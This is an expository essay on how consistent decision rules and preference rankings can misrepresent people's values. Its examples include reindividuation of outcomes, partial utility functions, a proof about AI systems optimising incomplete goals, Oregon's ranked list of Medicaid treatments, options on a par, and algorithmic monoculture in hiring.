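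These are also the choices made by the friend in Chambers and Hayashi's example. If the friend is the dinner guest, you should buy the apple, because only good manners stopped her from taking it. If she is the person who declined the cocaine, you should invite her to tea, provided you know that no drugs are involved. She chose to stay at home because of what she learned about her host from the offer, and she had not been hiding that preference out of politeness. The right answer is y for the dinner guest and x for the person offered cocaine, though the pattern of choices is identical. No rule that uses only the pattern can get both right, whatever weights it gives to the menus.

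Bossert and Suzumura add the missing information by listing the options that a social norm forbids on particular menus. The guest's choice then only has to be at least as good as the other options the norm allows. Since the norm forbids taking the last apple, leaving it isn't evidence that she prefers nothing to an apple. The method can represent any norm, but somebody has to supply the right one. An examiner who declared every rejected option forbidden could make any set of choices pass as consistent.

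### Describing outcomes too finely

The philosopher John Broome showed that the same problem arises when people defend a cycle by describing its outcomes in more detail. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) retells his example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly.

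Maurice can remove the cycle by splitting "home" into two outcomes. He then ranks staying at home when the alternative is Rome first, followed by Rome, mountaineering, and staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering. This ranking seems a fair description of what he cares about.

Anyone can do the same, however. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Call A "A₁" when the alternative is B and "A₂" when it is C. The preferences now run

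A₁, B, C, A₂

from best to worst, and the cycle has gone. Filipović gives the example of Herb, who wants only the highest return on his investments. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates certain shares when he sees them next to certain others. If Herb may count "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" as a separate outcome, his preferences are as consistent as Maurice's. If everyone may do this, transitivity forbids nothing.

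Broome answers that two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice is such a difference, if staying at home really would be cowardly. Herb cares only about returns, and a Fiat share earns the same whatever else was on offer, so choosing it counts as the same outcome in each case. Broome also offers a version in which people may divide outcomes as finely as they like but must be indifferent between those that don't differ in a way that matters.

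Either version requires a judgment about what it is rational to care about. Many decision theorists hoped to avoid that judgment. Following David Hume, they hold that a preference can be irrational only in combination with others. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, explains why Broome thinks this view is unstable. If its supporters allow every distinction, they can't criticise any pattern of choices. If they forbid some distinctions, they have to say that certain preferences are irrational in themselves.

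Filipović objects that Broome's rule is hard to apply. Suppose Maurice isn't worried about cowardice, but expects that if he turned down mountaineering he would watch a documentary about mountains and feel silly. To decide whether this justifies splitting "home" in two, we need to know whether feeling silly makes staying at home worse in a way that should count, which is the question the rule was supposed to settle. If silliness counts, it is unclear why Herb's hatred doesn't. Filipović suggests accepting that transitivity is required for only some kinds of decision.

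The philosopher James Dreier would let Maurice's other preferences decide. We could ask him whether he would rather go mountaineering or have the kind of stay at home he would have if the alternative were Rome. He can never face that choice, but his answer might show whether he cares about what he turned down. Mamou replies that this test isn't always reliable. Someone whose cycle has a different cause, such as feeling homesick in Rome when she could have stayed at home, might answer either way and still have sensible preferences.

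An observer can also look for the same concern in a person's other choices. If the dinner guest cares about manners, she will probably leave the last biscuit as well as the last apple. A distinction that explains many choices deserves more trust than one invented to explain a single cycle. Such a pattern helps to establish what someone cares about, but even if Herb hated the same pairs of shares every week, that wouldn't show that his hatred should guide his investments.

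### Wanting to be consistent

Stuart Armstrong, who helped to prove that behaviour alone can't reveal a person's goals, thinks that people's preferences about their own preferences determine which of their choices count as inconsistent. For example, he wants food when he is hungry but not after lunch, and he likes chocolate fondue and vegetables at different times, but none of this seems inconsistent to him. A person who repeatedly diets, overeats and fasts may well have a problem, but there is no sharp line between that pattern and ordinary changes of appetite.

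He makes the same point about a well-known argument against cyclic preferences. In that argument, someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley, and San Francisco to San Jose wastes money on endless taxi rides. But someone who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes to spend weekends in San Jose has a good reason to keep travelling between them.

Suppose you want to see friends several times a week, but not all the time. Armstrong describes three ways to interpret this:

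- It is an error. Either you want company or you don't, so you should pick one or drop the wish altogether.
- It is a real preference for a certain average amount of company.
- It is a means to something else, such as feeling connected to people, and you could do without friends if something else gave you that feeling.

Interpreting too many of a person's wishes as errors leaves her with few. Interpreting all of them as real preferences turns every passing mood into a value, and interpreting too many as means to other ends could reduce a full life to one or two pleasant feelings. All three interpretations can produce consistent preferences, so we can't use consistency to choose between them. Armstrong would ask what the person wants her preferences to be like. His own favourite film depends on his mood, and he would like more control over his moods but would not want to lose them.

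This offers a reply to Katja Grace's question about why people who lose money by trading in a circle should change their preferences. They have a reason to change if they would rather not be the kind of person who does that. But people's preferences about their preferences can also conflict. The canteen customer might want to be more spontaneous and also to eat more predictably, and the cook would then have the same problem with those preferences.

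### Missing and forgotten values

A complete ranking can also hide that a person had no view about some of the options. In *Two More Decision Theory Problems for Humans*, Wei Dai calls this the partial utility function problem. If we think of a person's values as a function from outcomes to numbers, the function is sometimes undefined. Dai, for example, doesn't know how to value outcomes that affect unimaginably large numbers of people.

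Suppose a plan has a 99% chance of an outcome worth 10 and a 1% chance of an outcome whose value, v, is unknown. Its expected utility is

0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × v = 9.9 + 0.01v

If v could be anything from −1,000 to 1,000, the plan is worth between −0.1 and 19.9, so we can't say whether it is better than a guaranteed 5. If v has no limits, even a tiny chance of the unknown outcome could outweigh everything else. Dai adds that people may not realise they have reached the edge of their values, because the function can return an essentially random number instead of "I don't know".

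Repair methods can also hide these gaps. If the canteen adds a dish, D, that the customer has never tried, D could go in any of four places in the ranking A, B, C. All four rankings are equally close to her actual preferences by niplav's count of added and removed arrows. A program that printed only one of them would add three preferences she doesn't have, between D and each of the other dishes.

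Dai's other problem concerns people who choose to change how they make decisions. Most people repeat what worked before, weigh consequences, follow moral rules, and do what they think a good parent or scientist would do. Someone who wants to be more rational may decide to rely only on weighing consequences. She will probably assume that this part of her already contains everything she values, but some of her values may exist only in the habits and roles she is giving up. A woman who visits her father because that is what daughters do may never have given the visits a value of their own.

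In the discussion afterward, one reader said this assumption is nearly always wrong, and that people they knew had lost important values because of it. When later asked for an example, another participant cited Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency executive convicted of fraud. Someone else thought the usual mistake was to weigh consequences badly, by considering only the immediate or easily observed ones. Another participant thought it much safer to judge whole histories of the world than only how things end up. A broken promise, for example, is part of the history even if everyone has forgotten it by the end.

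One commenter proposed a test for whether to switch to a simpler decision method. A person would compare what the old and new methods recommend across a range of situations and measure how wrong the new recommendations seem by the old standards. She would switch if the gain in simplicity outweighed the average loss. This would reveal some of the losses beforehand, but it would miss values that matter only in situations she didn't think of, and she would have to decide how much simplicity is worth.

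In a discussion about whether to stop describing people as having utility functions, one participant warned that wrong values are often worse than irrationality, and that we shouldn't act as if we have a utility function until we know how to find the right one.

For example, suppose that after her 30 lunches the customer adopts the ranking A, B, C and follows it perfectly for another 30 days, with the same pairs of dishes. If that is her true ranking, she will choose the better dish 30 times, up from 19 when her choices were inconsistent. But if her true ranking is C, A, B, which fitted her original choices almost as well, she will choose the better dish only 10 times, down from 17.

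## What a consistent decision rule leaves out

The canteen customer who follows the wrong ranking perfectly does worse than she did when her choices were inconsistent. People who write rules for hospitals, employers or AI systems run the same risk on a larger scale. Their rules may omit something they value, or rank options they would have declined to rank. If many institutions adopt the same rule, they will all make the same mistakes.

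### Leaving out something valuable

Suppose a council has $10 million to divide between roads and parks. The true value of a budget is the square root of the spending on roads plus the square root of the spending on parks, both in millions, so each extra million does less good than the one before. An even split is best:

√5 + √5 ≈ 4.47

But nobody can agree on how to measure what parks are worth, so the council adopts a rule that counts only roads. It then spends everything on roads:

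√10 + √0 ≈ 3.16

The only equally bad way to spend the whole $10 million is to put it all into parks. Yet the rule is simple, and it is consistent because it ranks every possible budget without cycles.

The rule may seem to work at first. If the council starts with $1 million for roads and $9 million for parks, the budget is worth 4, and moving money to roads raises this to 4.47 at the even split. The roads improve with every transfer, but after the even split the value of the budget falls, to 4 when parks have $1 million left and to 3.16 when they have nothing.

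*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves that this can happen whenever someone pursues an incomplete goal hard enough. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives an AI system a goal that counts only some of them. The system then improves those attributes as far as it can. If it settles on a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum, because the system could otherwise reduce an omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to improve one that counts.

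This isn't always harmful. If the value of the budget were simply roads plus parks, every division of the $10 million would be worth 10, and ignoring parks would cost nothing. The main theorem gives conditions under which the harm has no limit:

- More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited.
- Changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than any level of value you care to name.
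- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

Under these conditions, the true value eventually falls below any level you choose, no matter which attributes the goal includes. Diminishing returns are the usual reason the second condition holds, because sacrificing one attribute for another eventually stops being worthwhile. The council's loss is limited because park spending can't fall below zero, but a town's trust in its council might have much further to fall.

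The theorem is about where the process ends, so it doesn't show that incomplete goals are useless. A council that moved $2 million from parks to roads and then stopped would have raised the value from 4 to 4.38. But if human values are as complex as Yudkowsky thinks, any rule short enough to write down will omit something, and people who follow it need to know when to stop.

One of the two precautions Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend is to have the system leave every omitted attribute as it is. If the council had $4 million in each budget and $2 million to spare, it would put the spare money into roads and raise the value from 4 to 4.45, close to the best possible. This precaution is difficult to follow because the system must avoid affecting many things that nobody has written down.

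The other precaution is to keep revising the goal. The person picks the attributes where a little more spending would currently add the most value, lets the system improve those for a while, and then chooses again. If the council started with $1 million for roads and $9 million for parks, it would count only roads until the budgets were equal. This method guarantees improvement only if the system never wastes resources, changes little between reviews, and lets the person change its goal. She has to notice what is getting worse, though she doesn't have to state her values in full. Combining the two precautions can achieve the best outcome.

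### Oregon's list of treatments

In 1987 Coby Howard, a seven-year-old boy in Oregon, needed a bone marrow transplant. Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, no longer covered the operation there, and he died that December. Perry and Hotze (2011), in *Oregon's Experiment with Prioritizing Public Health Care Services*, describe what followed. John Kitzhaber, a state senator and former emergency doctor, argued that thousands of poor Oregonians lacked even basic care. In 1989 the legislature created a commission to rank treatments by importance. Legislators would decide how far down the list the state could afford to go but could not change the order.

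The commission began with a formula. In outline, it was

cost per well-year = cost of treatment / (years of benefit × gain in well-being)

where a well-year is the equivalent of a year in good health, and the gain is the difference between having the treatment and not having it. Specialists estimated the effects of thousands of treatments, mostly from clinical experience. *Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, part of a 1992 report for Congress, explains how the commission measured well-being. Interviewers telephoned 1,001 Oregonians and asked them to rate 23 symptoms and six kinds of limitation, such as needing help to eat, from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (good health).

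This example uses invented figures and measures well-being on a scale from 0 to 1. A $100 dental treatment that raises a child's well-being by 0.05 for 10 years produces half a well-year, at $200 per well-year. A $10,000 operation that raises a dying patient's expected well-being by 0.5 for 20 years produces 10 well-years, at $1,000 per well-year. The formula therefore ranks the dental treatment higher, though the operation does its patient 20 times as much good.

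In May 1990 Oregonians saw a ranked list of about 2,000 procedures that might have led the state to pay for tooth caps but not for emergency appendicitis surgery. DiPrete and Coffman, who both worked on the plan, report in *A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon* that treatment for teeth displaced by thumb-sucking ranked above moderately expensive and moderately effective treatments for very serious conditions. The list conflicted with the judgment of every commissioner, doctors and non-doctors alike.

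If the aim is to produce as many well-years as possible, the dental treatment should come first. The price of one operation would buy 100 dental treatments, which would produce 50 well-years instead of 10. Robert, the hospital administrator who had to choose between a transplant and dialysis machines, could reason this way because both of his options would save lives. The commissioners evidently didn't think that straightening enough people's teeth could be worth as much as saving a life. DiPrete and Coffman write that the formula measured the cost of remedying a condition but not how important it was to treat it.

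Poor data may also have been to blame. Tengs, Meyer and colleagues, in *Oregon's medicaid ranking and cost-effectiveness*, compared the state's lists with published estimates of cost-effectiveness. The 1990 list was meant to rank treatments by cost-effectiveness, but it had almost no correlation with these estimates (−.08). The correlation rose to .39 for the next list, even though the commission had by then abandoned the formula. The outcry in 1990 is therefore weaker evidence against ranking treatments by cost-effectiveness than people often suppose.

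For the 1991 list, the commission sorted treatments into 17 categories and ranked the categories, partly based on public meetings. Treatments that prevent death from an acute illness and lead to full recovery came first, followed by maternity care. Preventive care for children was fourth and comfort care was seventh. Within each category, the commission ranked treatments by effectiveness and cost, then moved some "by hand" where the result still seemed wrong. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the new list had 709 entries, with treatment for bacterial pneumonia at the top.

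The categories restored much of what the formula had left out. Appendicitis now belonged in the top category because it can kill and surgery usually cures it. Comfort care for dying patients produces few well-years, but the Oregon Health Services Commission's *Prioritization of Health Services* (1991) classed it as essential, partly because it shows a community's compassion.

Federal lawyers then objected that the telephone survey might reflect prejudice against people with disabilities. On the Californian scale that Oregon had adapted, a missing or paralysed limb reduced well-being by 0.333, so keeping someone with that condition alive for a year would count as at most 0.667 of a well-year. The commission had to remove the survey results and rely more on its own judgment. The dispute continued in 2024, when *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*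 urged Oregon's legislators to ban a similar measure.

In 2006 the commission returned to using a formula, this time a longer one. It gave each of nine categories a weight, from 100 for maternity and newborn care down to 1 for inconsequential care. It also rated each condition for its effects on healthy life, suffering, other people and vulnerable groups, and took account of how well the treatment worked. The new formula included several concerns that the 1990 formula had left out, but it used cost, which the 1990 formula had been built around, only to break ties. If one treatment scores slightly higher than another, it stays ahead even if it costs 100 times as much, so the state may get less health for its money.

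### Options on a par

To rank 709 treatments, the commissioners had to decide many comparisons that they might have preferred to leave open. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that some pairs of options are "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't equally good either. As she explains in *Human in the Loop!*, each option is typically better in some respects, and their overall value is similar. Careers often fit this description.

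Her small-improvement argument is meant to show that such options aren't equal. Suppose you are choosing between becoming a lawyer and becoming a philosopher, and after careful thought neither seems better. If the two careers were equal, a law job with an extra $100 a year would have to be better than the philosophy job. But the extra $100 improves the law job without making it seem better than the philosophy job, so the careers weren't equal.

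No single scale can represent the preferences of someone who ranks neither law nor philosophy above the other, and still doesn't when law comes with an extra $100. If the two careers had the same score, the $100 would put law ahead, and if they had different scores, one would already be ahead. The official who couldn't compare literacy with longer life had the same kind of preferences, and a ranking that compared them anyway might misrepresent her values even if it prevented waste.

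The pattern has other explanations. You may not know which career is better, or "better" may be too vague to settle the matter, as Broome has argued. Or the careers may be impossible to compare. Chang rejects this last view by imagining a dreadful philosophy job that is clearly worse than the law job. If we improve it in small steps until it becomes the good philosophy job, it would be odd for a single step to make it incomparable with the law job. Someone who thinks the problem is vagueness can answer that small steps also reduce a heap of sand to a few grains, with no single step at which it stops being a heap.

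Chang thinks the explanation matters for how we choose. In her view, tossing a coin is acceptable when we are uncertain or can't compare the options, but not when they are on a par. She says we can instead commit ourselves to one, which gives us a new reason to choose it. In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview with an Oxford student newspaper, she compares AI systems that make such choices for us to well-meaning parents who pick their child's career. The career may be a good one, but the child loses the chance to decide what kind of person to become. This seems right for careers, but not for minor choices such as which dessert to order, where tossing a coin would do no harm.

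Chang wants AI systems to recognise these choices and hand them to people. *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, describes a one-year project to build simple prototypes. In recruitment, for example, a program would flag two candidates who are on a par. The hiring committee would say which qualities matter most in this case, and the program would also use their answer in later recommendations.

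One way to build such a program is to keep several scores for each option and rank one option above another only if it is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. If law scores 8 for pay and 4 for freedom, and philosophy scores 3 for pay and 9 for freedom, then neither career ranks above the other, and a raise for the lawyer improves the law job without changing that. This test is too cautious, because it also wouldn't rank law above a job that paid far less and offered very slightly more freedom. To fix this, the designer has to decide how much of one quality makes up for a loss of another, which is part of the judgment the scores were meant to avoid.

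Wang (2025) argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that systems built to optimise several objectives can't identify incomparable options, and that asking a person is not enough in many settings. Software that makes thousands of decisions an hour often can't wait for a committee to meet, as a recruiter can.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* argues more broadly that one utility function captures too little of what people value. A utility function can record that breaking a promise is worse than being late, but not that it is worse because it is a betrayal. People use reasons like this to form their preferences and to judge new kinds of cases. The paper supports single numerical goals for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade one value against another. For other tasks, it proposes that AI systems follow standards agreed on by the people affected and suited to the system's role,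 such as those of a good assistant. These standards can also conflict, so someone may still have to decide which comes first.

A fixed budget forces some comparisons, whatever we think of parity. In 1995 Oregon paid for the first 581 of 745 treatments. Ranking all 745 settles 277,140 pairwise comparisons, but choosing which to fund settles only the 95,284 between a funded treatment and an unfunded one. The state didn't need to know whether maternity care was more important than treating pneumonia, because it could afford both. A commission could have sorted the treatments into "fund", "don't fund" and "undecided", and debated only those near the funding line. It would have had to reopen the debate whenever the budget changed, but it would not have claimed more precision than its members' judgments supported.

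### One rule used everywhere

When two job applicants are on a par, different employers may reasonably choose differently. But if they all use the same program, and it puts technical skill ahead of teaching ability, none of them will choose the better teacher. Researchers call this algorithmic monoculture, after the planting of a single crop, which one disease can wipe out.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.2 million job applications that passed through a company called pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks. The company's programs then recommended some applicants to 156 employers, who were unlikely to consider the rest.

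Of the people who applied for four jobs, 10% were recommended for none. If the decisions had been independent and every job had the average rejection rate of 41.8%, the figure would have been about 3%. Of those who applied for ten jobs, 4% were recommended for none. In a more careful comparison using each job's own rejection rate, Bommasani and colleagues again found more people rejected for every job they applied for than independent decisions would produce.

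The researchers also had the company run 939 applicants through 495 of its programs. Every applicant got recommendations from at least 52 of them. But when the researchers simulated people applying for a wider range of jobs than they really did, an applicant needed 25 applications to reduce the chance of being rejected everywhere to below 0.1%. If the programs' decisions had been independent, 10 would have been enough.

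These results don't show how many of the rejections were mistakes. Some applicants may have been poorly suited to most of the jobs, in which case competent judges working separately would also have tended to reject them. Bommasani and colleagues found no excess of repeated rejections in an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms. But those applicants were fictitious, and the experimenters had designed their applications to be about equally appealing, which left employers less to agree about.

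In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that employers who share a hiring program need not leave more people without work than employers who use separate ones. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left out however the employers choose. Once the first employer hires its top choice, the applicant it ranked second may be the next employer's first choice. A shared program can exclude a whole group if it is strongly biased against that group, but separate programs can do the same if each ranks other applicants slightly higher.

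They take more seriously the objection that a shared program loses information. Raghavan and Jon Kleinberg showed in 2021 how this can happen when two firms each hire one person. However accurate the firms' own programs are, a more accurate shared program can exist that each firm would prefer, even though the two people hired would be better on average if neither firm used it. Separate programs make different mistakes, so the second firm's program may identify a good applicant whom the first firm's missed.

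A single program that combined all the separate ones could do at least as well as they do, but Hedden and Raghavan doubt whether this would be practical. Variety also produces new evidence, because if no employer ever hires the kind of person the shared program rejects, nobody can discover that the program was wrong. And variety doesn't always require worse programs. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) notes that there are often many equally accurate models that disagree about individual people.

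Some markets limit the damage from models making the same choices. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) studied freight markets in which language models make the decisions. The models agreed extremely closely on the first day, but whether this lasted depended on the market's institutions, since prices, capacities and ratings changed in response to their choices. A hiring program whose scores never change lacks this feedback.

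### Rules and case-by-case judgment

Someone who decides each case separately can also forget parks, underrate comfort care or reject good applicants. Human judges are inconsistent as well as biased, and they rarely leave a record of what they overlooked. The best argument for an explicit rule is that other people can read it, test it on cases they understand, and change it.

In the hiring study, the company's programs recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants across all jobs. American regulators may suspect discrimination when the ratio between these rates is below 0.8, and here it was 0.90. But when Bommasani and colleagues checked each job separately, the ratio for Black applicants was significantly below 0.8 in 10.6% of jobs. They could discover this because the programs had scored every applicant and the company had kept the scores. They also needed the company's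 permission to see the data, so a consistent rule is easier to correct than a person's private judgment only if it isn't kept secret.

Oregon was already rationing care before it drew up a ranked list of treatments. Medicaid covered some treatments and not others, and little-known officials were responsible for the gaps. States could also save money by paying doctors so little that they turned patients away, or by removing people from the programme. Other states dropped thousands of families this way with little protest. A family that loses its coverage loses treatment for pneumonia and appendicitis as well as tooth caps, but nobody publishes a table showing this. The 1990 list caused an outcry because anyone could see which treatments it ranked highest, and the commission replaced it within about a year.

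The list also made it clear who was responsible. When another child needed a treatment that Medicaid didn't cover, legislators would have to defend the line they had drawn. Some health scholars concluded from the angry debate that it was better to let doctors ration care at the bedside instead. A doctor can notice facts about a patient that no list includes. But a doctor treating one patient doesn't see the people who will go without care as a result, and two doctors may treat the same patient differently.

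DiPrete and Coffman credit the list with helping to extend coverage to about 1.5 million people, though others give more of the credit to a cigarette tax and to managed care, which may have controlled costs. The list itself saved little, because the funded treatments cost about 90% as much as all the treatments together. It also did not stop less visible cuts. The federal government was reluctant to let Oregon remove treatments when money ran short, so the state changed who was eligible and what it paid providers. After it introduced or raised premiums in 2003, enrolment in the part of the programme that covered additional poor adults fell from 104,000 to 49,000, and the list no longer determined which treatments were covered for the people who left.

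Making the rule public also didn't give everyone an equal say in correcting it. Most people at the public meetings worked in health care, and the poor and uninsured, whose treatment was at stake, were under-represented. That would have been a problem under any system, but with a published list, they or anyone acting for them could at least point to the treatment they wanted moved.
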